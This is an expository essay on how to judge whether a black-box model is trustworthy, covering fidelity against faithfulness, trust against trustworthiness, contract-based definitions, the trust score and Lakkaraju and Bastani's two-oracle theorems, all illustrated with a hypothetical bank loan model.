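# Whether a black-box model is trustworthy: definitions, user studies and ground truth

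## Why accuracy and explanations do not settle whether to trust a model

A black-box model is a computer model whose outputs users can see but whose inner workings they cannot see or cannot follow. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, hospitals to suggest diagnoses, and banks to score loan applications. The person who decides whether to put a model into use, such as a judge, doctor or official, often has little more to go on than its scores on test cases and an explanation of its behaviour. Researchers who study trust in black-box models ask whether people decide well on such evidence. To answer this, they need an account of what makes a model trustworthy that does not depend on whether anybody trusts it.

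Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a model can be a black box. It may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. An official using the model sees about the same thing in both cases, which is the facts entered and the answer returned.

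Suppose a bank has a model that uses an applicant's income, existing debt, missed payments and postcode to output "lend" or "refuse". The model refuses anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income and anyone who lives in the north of the city, but nobody at the bank knows this rule. A real black box would be far more complicated, but this rule is enough to show why it is difficult to decide whether to trust a model.

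### What a test score leaves open

Suppose the bank tests the model on 1,000 old loans, and the model correctly predicts whether the borrower defaulted in 900 of them. This 90% accuracy is evidence for trusting the model, but it rests on assumptions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) lists them: the test cases are correctly labelled and resemble future cases, the world does not change much in between, and the metric measures what the user cares about. Each of these can fail at the bank. The old loans went only to applicants its officers approved, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the model is for those they rejected. If a large employer opens in the north, postcode will predict default less well than before. Accuracy also does not measure whether the bank treats northerners fairly.

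Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, show how badly a test score can mislead. They trained two versions of a text classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, one on the original messages and the other after removing many of the words that would not help with other texts. For example, the word "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On held-out messages from the same newsgroups, the uncleaned version scored 94.0% and the cleaned one 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages about the same subjects, the uncleaned version scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. Anyone who had chosen by test score would have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers picked this dataset because they knew of its defects, so the result shows that such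 reversals happen but not how often.

### Explanations, fidelity and faithfulness

The bank might therefore also ask for an explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, such as a list of rules, a ranking of features or a text. Often it is a small model that imitates the large one. Suppose the bank receives these rules: refuse if debts exceed half a year's income or the applicant has missed a payment; otherwise lend.

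It is easy to measure how well the explanation imitates the model by running both on the same applicants. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) write B for the black box, E for the explanation and L(E, B) for the average loss between their outputs, which in the simplest case is the share of inputs on which they differ. Fidelity is then 1 − L(E, B). Suppose the two differ on 50 of 1,000 applicants. Twenty are northerners with modest debts who have never missed a payment, whom the model refuses and the explanation would accept. The other thirty live elsewhere and have missed a payment, and the model accepts them while the explanation would refuse them. L(E, B) is therefore 0.05 and fidelity is 95%. This figure holds only for these applicants, and the same explanation of the same model would score lower in a city where missed payments and postcode were not correlated.

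Faithfulness is a different property, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The bank's explanation is poor by that standard because it leaves out postcode, which the model uses, and includes missed payments, which the model ignores. It imitates the model well only because most northerners in this city happen to have missed a payment. If every northerner and nobody else had missed one, fidelity would be 100%, but the explanation would still name the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way.

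An unfaithful explanation can suggest a defect that the model does not have, as well as hide a real one. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Since both features correlate with race in the data, an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions yet misstate the reason for every one. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

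Rudin goes further and argues that explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model completely would make the model superfluous. A short rule can agree with a black box on every case at hand, so this is too strong as a claim about fidelity. It is hard to dispute as a claim about faithfulness, because a short account of a complicated computation has to leave something out. Rudin proposes replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reply in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify.

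The official cannot close the gap by reading the explanation more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that people can judge only plausibility. Somebody who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. At the bank, the false explanation is more convincing than the true one, because missed payments are a sensible ground for refusing credit and a postcode is not. A faithful explanation would not be enough either, because the reader also needs some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues observe that a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree about an expert matter and still have no ground for trusting it.

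### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance need to be distinguished, although everyday speech treats them as close in meaning. Trustworthiness is a model's capacity to do what people rely on it to do. Trust is a person's attitude or decision towards the model. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's answer.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, whose formal definitions build on this distinction, hold that trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. They call the result misuse where trust exceeds trustworthiness, and disuse where it falls short. For a loan officer the possibilities are these:

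| | The officer trusts the model | The officer does not trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can do what the bank relies on it to do** | The bank gets the benefit of a sound model | Disuse: the officer sets a sound model aside |
| **The model cannot do it** | Misuse: the officer refuses northerners on the model's word | The officer keeps a faulty model out of service |

Both kinds of error occur. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the empirical literature, says that people often trust untrustworthy models and that no model, however trustworthy, is trusted by everyone every time. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. An officer can also land in the top left cell by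 luck, for example by trusting a sound model because of its polished screen design. The officer would have trusted a faulty model with the same screens just as much.

Reliance does not always follow from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have to use a system they think little of. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), one quoted complaint was that AI is "terrible at math", yet students turned to it because it was the only help available at two in the morning. That study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, which show that trust and reliance can differ but do not measure how often. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with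 the AI's advice. Agreement is itself an uncertain sign of reliance, because a loan officer who agrees with a model's recommendation to refuse an applicant might have refused anyway.

### Trusting a model and accepting an answer

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The bank faces both decisions, since its board must decide whether to install the model and an officer must decide whether to accept a particular refusal.

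The model might refuse an applicant from the south of the city who has heavy debts, and a local explanation, which covers a single case, might give debt as the reason. If that explanation is faithful, it also makes financial sense, so the officer may well accept the refusal. But it doesn't show that the model also refuses people for living in the north, and neither would explanations for a hundred applicants from the south. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore select a varied set of explained cases for a user who has to judge the whole model. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly match local explanations to people who review every decision, and global explanations, which summarise the model's overall behaviour, to people who must validate the model before it runs without human review.

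A person can also accept answers from a model that nobody should install. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose the bank's model, moved to another city, is right about 90% of applicants with debts and 10% of applicants without, and the two groups are equally large, so its overall accuracy is 50%. An officer who knows the pattern can accept the answers about the first group with some confidence and would do well to reverse the others. Conversely, a judge might approve of COMPAS in general and still be right to depart from its score in a particular case. According to Rudin, the score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to add that manually.

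Evidence relevant to one decision can therefore be worthless for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case in which a program explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users take the better-looking highlights as a sign of a correct answer and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. A study that measured only correct decisions would count the program as a success, even though a user who believed the highlights would misunderstand the model.

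### The claim that explanations help, and what a test of it needs

The link between explanation and trust is older than deep learning. Davis and colleagues recount that, from about 2000, developers of recommender systems offered explanations so that a sceptical public would accept the recommendations. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME to help people decide when to trust a classifier and when not to. LIME explains a single output of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. That year the American defence research agency DARPA also announced a programme to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

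Many later studies assumed that explanations raise trust. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) named this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, and Visser and colleagues discuss it under that name. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.20. A strong correlation would not in itself be good, since an explanation that raised the bank's trust in its present model would do harm. It matters more whether explanations improve people's decisions, and recent evidence suggests they may not. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over these stages without a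 matching gain in accuracy. The researchers could check single answers against an answer key, but testing whether people approve the right models requires a different kind of key.

In machine learning, ground truth is the correct output against which researchers score a model's actual output. It is easy to get for a photograph, because somebody can look at the picture and write "dog", and almost anyone else would write the same. For a loan, the bank waits to see whether the borrower repays. An oracle, in the same literature, is an idealised function that gives correct answers and can be queried without knowing how it produces them. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that there is a correct answer to whether a black box is trustworthy, and they represent it by an oracle that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no.

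Such a function is easier to write down than to compute, because nobody can label the bank's model "trustworthy" just by looking at it, as they could label a photograph "dog". The label depends on what the bank relies on the model for. The same model may predict default well enough but treat the districts of the city unacceptably, and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues note that no single model can satisfy all the formal measures of "fair treatment" at once. The label also covers future applicants. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked experts for a verdict in their study of bail decisions, but this relies on human judgement, which is what is being tested.

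One way round this is to stipulate which predictions are untrustworthy. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues picked a quarter of a classifier's features at random and declared them untrustworthy. They then removed those features from each test case and labelled the prediction untrustworthy if it changed. They could use these labels to score simulated users, simple programs that accepted or rejected predictions on the basis of the explanations alone. The bank could do the same by ruling that postcode should not affect its decisions. It could then list every untrustworthy answer, namely the refusals of northerners with modest debts. But the labels would be only as good as the ruling. If the bank's debt threshold were also unreasonable, every refusal that rested on it would still be labelled trustworthy.

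## Definitions of trustworthiness as a property of the model

The bank's ruling that postcode should not affect a loan is a narrow definition of trustworthiness. It replaces a vague question about the model with a stated requirement that somebody can check the model against. Researchers have proposed several more general definitions of this kind, which differ mainly in who sets the requirement and what it covers.

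### Trustworthy to a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define a model as trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of maintaining C. A contract is any model behaviour that people count on in a given context, and Jacovi and colleagues insist that it be explicit. The definition therefore refers to a model and a contract but not to a user.

Suppose the bank writes two contracts. One requires the model to predict default correctly for at least 85% of applicants in this city. The other requires it to accept northerners and southerners with equal debts at the same rate. The model scored 90% on old loans, so it is trustworthy to the accuracy contract if the test was sound. It is not trustworthy to the equal-rates contract, because it refuses every northerner. We therefore can't say whether the model is trustworthy without naming a contract. The definition also requires the model to be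 capable of keeping the contract, so it is still not trustworthy to the equal-rates contract in a month when no northerner applies, because it would refuse any who did.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defines a system's trustworthiness profile as the full set of contracts it must keep, and adds a function for how well the system keeps them at a given time. In his toy example, the profile holds a single contract, to maintain accuracy above 90%. The level is 1 when accuracy is at least 0.9, 0.5 when it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The bank's model would start at 1. If a new employer in the north changed who defaults and accuracy fell to 0.82, the level would drop to 0.5. Someone has to choose these thresholds and levels, and Ferrario acknowledges that no universal standard exists for formulating contracts.

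### Warranted trust

Someone who trusts a sound model because of its polished screens is right only by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues therefore define warranted trust by its cause. A person's trust in a model to keep a contract is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. Under their interventionist test, it must be possible, at least in theory, to change the person's trust by changing the model's capacity to keep the contract.

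Trust that comes from the screens fails this test. A large budget tends to produce both a good model and a good interface, but the interface does not make the model accurate. To run the test at the bank, an experimenter could keep the screens and replace the model with one that is right 60% of the time. If the officer's trust stayed the same however long the worse model ran, it came from the screens and was unwarranted even before the switch, when the model was good.

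Trust in a trustworthy model can be unwarranted even if nobody who relies on the model is ever disappointed. The bank's records would not reveal the problem. A study that compared people's trust with the quality of a single model would also miss it, since the two might match by luck. To detect it, the researcher needs at least two versions of the model that differ in quality but look alike to the user.

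As worded, the test requires only that trust change, so an officer whose trust rose as the model got worse would pass. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) adopt more precise terms from research on automation. Calibration is how well trust matches trustworthiness, resolution is how closely changes in trust match changes in trustworthiness, and specificity is the ability to distinguish the parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. The officer who bases trust on the screens may be well calibrated today but have no resolution.

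Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources. The first is the model's reasoning, which gives rise to intrinsic trust. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and that process has to match what the user already regards as acceptable reasoning. The user's standard can be modest, for example that a text classifier should not decide by counting commas. An official who read the bank model's true rule would probably accept the part about debts and object to the part about the north.

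Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The user can take an expert's word, look at how the model has performed in service, or test it on chosen cases. A service record is realistic, but nobody controls which cases come up, whereas a test set can target one contract. The bank could check how the model treats the two districts by making up pairs of applicants who differ only in address. The model would refuse the northerner and accept the southerner in every pair with modest debts.

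Extrinsic trust also requires a trustworthy evaluation, meaning one that a model can pass only if it can keep the contract. The test on 1,000 old loans fails this condition for the equal-rates contract, because a model that refuses all northerners scored 90% on it.

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM), which adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another's traits to describe how they judge AI systems. The paper defines actual trustworthiness as the degree to which a system's characteristics match a person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. Perceived trustworthiness is that person's estimate of actual trustworthiness.

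Under this definition, whether a system is trustworthy thus depends on facts about the system and one person's standards, so the result can differ between people. In one of their examples, a novice might judge a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85% accuracy, while an expert who does well unaided might require 95%. People with the same standard can also get different results. Two patients might both require a system to classify melanomas with 90% accuracy. If it achieves 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is trustworthy for a light-skinned patient but not for a dark-skinned one. At the bank, an officer who judges 85% of applicants correctly alone could call the 90% model trustworthy as a predictor, but a colleague who judges 94% correctly could not.

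Once an officer's standards are fixed, whether the model meets them is a matter of fact, not opinion, and the officer can be wrong about it. But Schlicker and colleagues accept that people who lower their standards raise the system's actual trustworthiness. If an officer stopped caring about districts, the model would become more trustworthy even though nobody had changed it. An advantage of a written contract is that other people can see when someone changes it.

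Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure, a certificate or the look of a screen. Schlicker and colleagues name four conditions for an accurate inference: relevance, availability, detection and utilization.

Relevance is how strongly a cue correlates with what the person wants to know. The overall accuracy figure would mislead the officer because it gives almost no information about districts. Some cues persuade people without being relevant to anything. For example, a human-like manner can make a system seem more trustworthy, but a designer could add it to any system, good or bad.

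A relevant cue also has to be available. A table of refusals by district and level of debt would answer the officer's question, but the vendor may keep it private. Even if the vendor publishes the table, detection can fail because the link is hard to see or because the officer is short of time and never opens it.

In the last step, utilization, the person interprets the cue and decides how much weight to give it. The officer might read the table and still rely on a dozen refusals that seemed sensible at the time. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale test results did. They also cite evidence that people give more weight to errors they encounter early in using a system than to later ones.

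An explanation is another cue in this scheme. The bank's false explanation, that the model rejects people for missed payments, is available and easy to notice, but it isn't relevant because it would look just as reasonable if the model were sound.

Many cues come from other people's assessments. A certifier might test the model only for accuracy and issue a label, and the officer might assume the label also covers fair treatment. The officer would then be wrong about the model even though the certifier had made no mistake.

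The TrAM is a conceptual model that the paper does not test. Nobody can directly measure its central quantity, a system's actual trustworthiness, so a researcher who wants to know how far perceptions differ from it must first find a proxy. An accurate perception may also be unwarranted. An officer who trusts a sound model because an uninformed colleague praised it has judged the model correctly, but on the basis of an irrelevant cue.

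### A score for single predictions

The definitions so far apply to a model as a whole, but an officer reviewing one refusal needs to know whether to trust that particular decision. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) offers a formula for this, called the trust score. Its inputs are the classifier's answer for the case, a set of past cases with known outcomes, and a measure of distance between cases. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings.

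The method first removes outliers from each class of past cases. It measures how wide a circle around each case must be to take in ten cases of the same class, and drops the share α with the widest circles. With 200 past defaulters and α = 0.05, it would drop the ten most isolated. It then computes

ξ(h, x) = (distance from x to the nearest class other than the predicted one) ÷ (distance from x to the predicted class),

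where h is the classifier, x is the new case, and the distance to a class means the distance to its nearest remaining member. A score below 1 means that the case lies closer to some other class than to the one the classifier chose.

Suppose the bank describes applicants by their debt in months of income and their number of missed payments, and counts one month and one payment as equal distances. A northerner owes three months' income and has missed no payments. The model refuses the loan, which amounts to predicting default. The nearest remaining defaulter owed seven months' income and had missed three payments, so the distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The nearest remaining borrower who repaid owed four months' income and had missed no payments, so the distance is 1. The score is 1/5, or 0.2, which the officer can take as a warning that the refusal is out of line with past cases. If the model had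 answered "lend", the score would have been 5.

The example also shows why the method drops outliers. A single unusual defaulter who owed three months' income and had missed one payment would lie at a distance of 1 and raise the score for the refusal from 0.2 to 1.

Jiang and colleagues connect the score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the features. No classifier that uses the same features can make fewer errors on average. Their main assumption is that if a case is closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another by a sufficient margin γ, the nearer class is more probable. The northerner is much closer to the borrowers who repaid, so repayment is more probable and the Bayes-optimal classifier would approve the loan that the model refused.

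Jiang and colleagues prove that, under this and some further assumptions about the data, the inference holds with high probability for all cases at once if the sample is large enough. Ignoring a correction for sampling error, a score below 1 − γ implies disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score above 1/(1 − γ) implies agreement. With γ = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and a score between them supports neither conclusion.

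A classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. If 55% of applicants with certain features repay and 45% default, the best possible answer is "lend", which is wrong 45% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim only that the score can show when a classifier makes an unreasonable decision, not that it can predict every error.

The score also depends on how the bank measures distance. Suppose it adds postcode as a third feature and counts the gap between north and south as ten units. If the applicant and the nearest defaulter live in the north, and every past borrower who repaid lived in the south, the distance to the nearest repayer becomes √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05, while the distance to the nearest defaulter is 5. The score for the same refusal rises from 0.2 to about 2, and the refusal now looks sound. A high score shows that an answer fits past cases,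 so if past lending gave few northerners a chance to repay, the score will reproduce that pattern.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five standard datasets with few features. It identified both correct and incorrect answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence, but the advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On image datasets, which have far more dimensions, they found little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, as essentially negative.

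*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later treated this as a general task, the trustworthiness prediction problem, which it defined as computing a score t(x) for each test case from the classifier and its labelled training data. In both formulations the only contract concerns the class labels, so they could account for the equal treatment of districts only if somebody changed the labels.

### Lists of properties

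Standards and guidelines define trustworthiness more broadly, by listing properties. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines list seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose treating each requirement as a source of contracts. When they matched the guidelines to existing documentation and methods of explanation, they found neither for some items, including accessibility and universal design.

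Lists of the properties that make AI trustworthy differ. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) examined roughly 100 sets of guidelines and found no single principle that all of them linked to trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and compared them with ISO 5723, an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and reliability and safety in only 3 each. The order might well differ in papers from engineering conferences. For large language models, the review cites a 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues that lists seven components, including resistance to misuse and adherence to social norms.

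A list of this kind produces one score per property, and a row of scores is not yet a verdict. Suppose the bank scores models on accuracy and on equal treatment, which it measures as the acceptance rate of northerners divided by that of southerners with similar debts. Its present model scores 0.90 and 0. A rival scores 0.82 and 0.90. Neither is better on both counts, so the bank needs weights to rank them and a threshold to say whether either is good enough. With a threshold of 0.85 on the weighted average, the outcome depends entirely on the weights:

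| | Present model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy 95%, equal treatment 5%** | 0.855, passes | 0.824, fails |
| **Accuracy 50%, equal treatment 50%** | 0.45, fails | 0.86, passes |
| **At least 0.85 required on each property** | Fails on equal treatment | Fails on accuracy |

An average lets a model make up for bad treatment of one group with good predictions elsewhere. Under the first set of weights, a model passes even if it refuses every northerner. Setting a separate minimum for each property prevents this, but may leave the bank with no acceptable model. The list of properties doesn't determine which rule is right.

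Reinhardt found that guidelines rarely discuss such conflicts, let alone resolve them. A developer can then satisfy the convenient principles and neglect the rest, and users cannot tell which ones the developer applied. She suggests shortening the lists or putting the principles in a strict order of priority. A strict order would remove the need for weights, but the bank would still have to decide what counts as satisfying the first principle before moving to the second.

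Choosing the rule would not help much if the scores were unsound. Mehrotra and colleagues report that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit method for verifying or validating trustworthiness. They also found that researchers confuse trust with trustworthiness when measuring them. A questionnaire on whether users find a system trustworthy measures what Schlicker and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, however carefully the researcher words it.

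### The objection that machines are only reliable

All these definitions apply the word "trustworthy" to a machine, but one philosophical objection is that trustworthiness requires the ability to recognise an obligation and choose to honour it. We rely on a bridge to hold, but it does not betray us if it falls. On this view, a model can likewise be reliable or unreliable but never trustworthy, because it has no goodwill and makes no promises. Reinhardt mentions giving up the notion of trustworthiness for AI as one possible response to the conflicts between principles, though she does not endorse it.

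Supporters of the contractual account can reply that the commitment belongs to people, who are able to make one, and that they keep or break it through the model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues take the idea of trust in a contract from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, who connect trust with commitment, and choose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the AI's developer. A northerner whom the bank refuses can reasonably resent the bank or its supplier. Liao and Sundar treat benevolence similarly. Psychologists ask whether a trusted person means well, while Liao and Sundar ask what intention lies behind the technology.

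Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add that they are concerned with automation to which users attribute intent, and allow that "reliance" may be the better word for users' attitude to machines they don't see this way. This part of the reply is weaker because it explains why people feel trust but not why the machine deserves it. Their definition of a trustworthy model doesn't mention intent, and a thermostat could satisfy it.

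Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes much of the objection. Researchers measure how reliably the model meets a stated requirement, and the moral part of trustworthiness lies with the people who answer for the model. The choice of word matters little in testing, since the same test would serve whether the property is called reliability or trustworthiness. But when something goes wrong, calling the model untrustworthy can draw attention away from whoever promised that it would work.

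### Outcomes and reasoning

The definitions differ mainly over whether good outcomes are enough. In the papers Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, some authors base trustworthiness on being able to interpret a system, and others on demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system. The trust score depends only on outcomes. Ferrario also considers only outcomes in one example, which treats two parcel-sorting machines with different models inside as identical as long as they do the same job and keep the same contracts equally well. Intrinsic trust, by contrast, depends on the model's reasoning, as does the bank's ruling against postcodes.

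A contract can concern a model's reasoning, such as "do not use postcode", or its outcomes, such as "accept northerners and southerners with equal debts at the same rate". Small changes in wording make a large difference. A model that ignored postcode and refused anyone who had missed a payment would keep the first contract but probably break the second, because most northerners in this city have missed a payment.

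Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues make trustworthiness depend partly on the user when they write that a model is more trustworthy if its observable decision process matches the user's priors. By that standard, a bank's model that refuses applicants because of their postcode would be more trustworthy simply because the official using it thought postcode a fair ground for refusal. Treating such a match as evidence of what the model can do would fit their own definition better, and that evidence is only as good as the user's priors.

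Judging a model by its outcomes measures what people want from it and requires no access to its workings. But the evidence covers only cases like those already tested, while somebody who knows how the model decides can predict what it will do elsewhere. When the new employer opens in the north, the bank can't tell from the old test score that the model will go on refusing people who can now repay, but an official who has read the rule can. However, the official needs a faithful account of the model's reasoning, which is hard to get for a real black box, and reasoning that looks sensible can still produce bad predictions. The bank's model does well on past outcomes and badly on reasoning, so anyone who wants a single yes or no on whether it is trustworthy, such as Lakkaraju and Bastani's oracle returns, has to decide which of the two counts.

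## The two-oracle framework and its theorems

Lakkaraju and Bastani leave that decision open in their framework and ask when a person who has seen an explanation will misjudge the model.

### The two oracles

The trust oracle, O(E), returns 1 if the user trusts the black box after seeing explanation E, and 0 otherwise. The ground-truth oracle, O*(B), returns 1 if black box B is trustworthy, and 0 otherwise. An explanation E of B is misleading if O(E) differs from O*(B).

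Suppose the bank is right to rule out postcode, so that O*(B) = 0 for its current model. An official reads the false explanation, which mentions only debts and missed payments, and approves the model. Then O(E) = 1, and the explanation is misleading.

Lakkaraju and Bastani concentrate on bad models that look good, but their definition also covers explanations that make a sound model look bad, where O(E) = 0 and O*(B) = 1. Rudin makes this complaint about ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) supports it with a replication. A model that included race predicted COMPAS scores well, as ProPublica had found, but for every such model the researchers could build another that left race out and was almost as accurate. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. If that is right,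 and COMPAS is otherwise sound, ProPublica's model made a sound model look bad.

The definition compares verdicts, so a misleading explanation is not the same as an unfaithful one. Suppose an explanation falsely indicates that the bank's model refuses everyone over sixty, and the official rejects the model for that reason. The explanation is unfaithful but not misleading, because the official has still reached the right verdict. A perfectly faithful explanation would mislead an official who thought postcode a fair ground for refusal.

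O depends only on the explanation, so if a sound model and an unsound one have the same explanation, the user will be wrong about one of them whatever they decide. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much a local explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the models that give the observed answer for the case at hand, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, by a standard measure of how well a set of models can fit random noise.

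Günther and colleagues prove that several popular kinds of explanation fail this test unless the user knows something more about the model. For example, a counterfactual explanation such as "you would have received the loan with €10,000 more income" is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if the user knows a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. The result does not carry over directly to the global explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani study, but it gives reason to take the problem of shared explanations seriously.

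### Estimating the oracles from features

Lakkaraju and Bastani need a rule for predicting what the oracles return before they can prove anything about misleading explanations. They assume users look mainly at which features a model or explanation contains, and they sort the features into three groups. Users expect desired features to appear, expect prohibited features not to appear, and are indifferent to ambivalent features. A model or explanation is acceptable if it contains the desired features and none of the prohibited ones.

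The estimate of the trust oracle, Ô(E), is 1 if E is acceptable and L(E, B), E's error in imitating B, is at most some tolerance τ. Otherwise it is 0. The estimate of the ground-truth oracle, Ô*(B), is 1 if B is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation potentially misleading if Ô(E) differs from Ô*(B).

Suppose the bank's official regards debts and missed payments as desired, income as ambivalent and postcode as prohibited, and tolerates an error of 0.05. The present model uses postcode and ignores missed payments, so it is unacceptable on both counts and Ô*(B) = 0. The false explanation uses debts, income and missed payments, and its error is exactly 0.05, so Ô(E) = 1 even though Ô*(B) = 0, which makes the explanation potentially misleading.

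The estimates are crude. Ô* does not depend on accuracy, so it would be 1 even for a model that lent only to people with many debts and missed payments. Ô is too strict when a sound model is hard to summarise. If the best short explanation of an acceptable model has a fidelity of 85%, then Ô(E) = 0 and Ô*(B) = 1, so the explanation counts as potentially misleading although it is only rough.

Lakkaraju and Bastani use the estimates only as a guide, then present models and explanations to people in an experiment on bail decisions. They produce the misleading explanations by controlling which features an explanation can mention while keeping its fidelity high.

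### Theorem 3.1: perfect fidelity can mislead

The first theorem is that at least one black box has an explanation that is potentially misleading despite having perfect fidelity, so one example is enough to prove it.

Let each input consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is a desired feature and x₂ a prohibited one. The first number comes from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve centred on zero, and the second always equals the first. The correct output is 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Now take

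B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The black box B uses the prohibited feature, so Ô*(B) = 0. The explanation E uses only the desired feature, so it is acceptable. Since x₁ = x₂ on every input that occurs, B and E always give the same output. L(E, B) is therefore 0, which is within any tolerance, and Ô(E) = 1. The two estimates differ, which completes the proof.

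B and E are still different functions. On the input (1, −1), E returns 1 because x₁ is positive, while B returns 0 because x₂ is negative. The distribution never produces this input, so it has no effect on L(E, B), and drawing more cases from the distribution would not reveal the difference. Someone who could feed the black box invented inputs could reveal it with this one alone. The bank can do much the same with its made-up pairs of applicants who differ only in address.

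The difference matters only if such inputs will occur. If x₁ and x₂ are two records of the same measurement, the input (1, −1) is a typing error. If they are missed payments and postcode, a new employer in the north could soon lead to many applicants who don't fit the usual correlation.

The example also works in reverse. If the black box uses x₁ and the explanation uses x₂, fidelity is still perfect, but Ô*(B) = 1 and Ô(E) = 0. A user who rejected the model would do so because of a feature it does not use.

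### Theorem 3.2: imperfect correlation

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated. The second theorem gives conditions under which a potentially misleading explanation exists anyway. It involves five models:

| Model | What it is |
|---|---|
| **B** | The black box, which is not acceptable |
| **E** | The best explanation of B, free to use any feature |
| **B₊** | The best acceptable black box |
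| **E′** | The best explanation of B₊, free to use any feature |
| **E₊** | The best acceptable explanation of B₊ |

Two quantities measure the error introduced by allowing only acceptable features. The restriction error, r = L(B₊, B), is how often the best acceptable black box differs from the actual one. It is small if the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones. The acceptable relative error, a = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), is the fidelity lost by explaining B₊ with acceptable features only. Lakkaraju and Bastani also expect this to be small, because B₊ does not use the prohibited features and its explanation should not need them.

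By the theorem, if Ô*(B) = 0 and L(E, B) + 2r + a ≤ τ, then E₊ is potentially misleading as an explanation of B.

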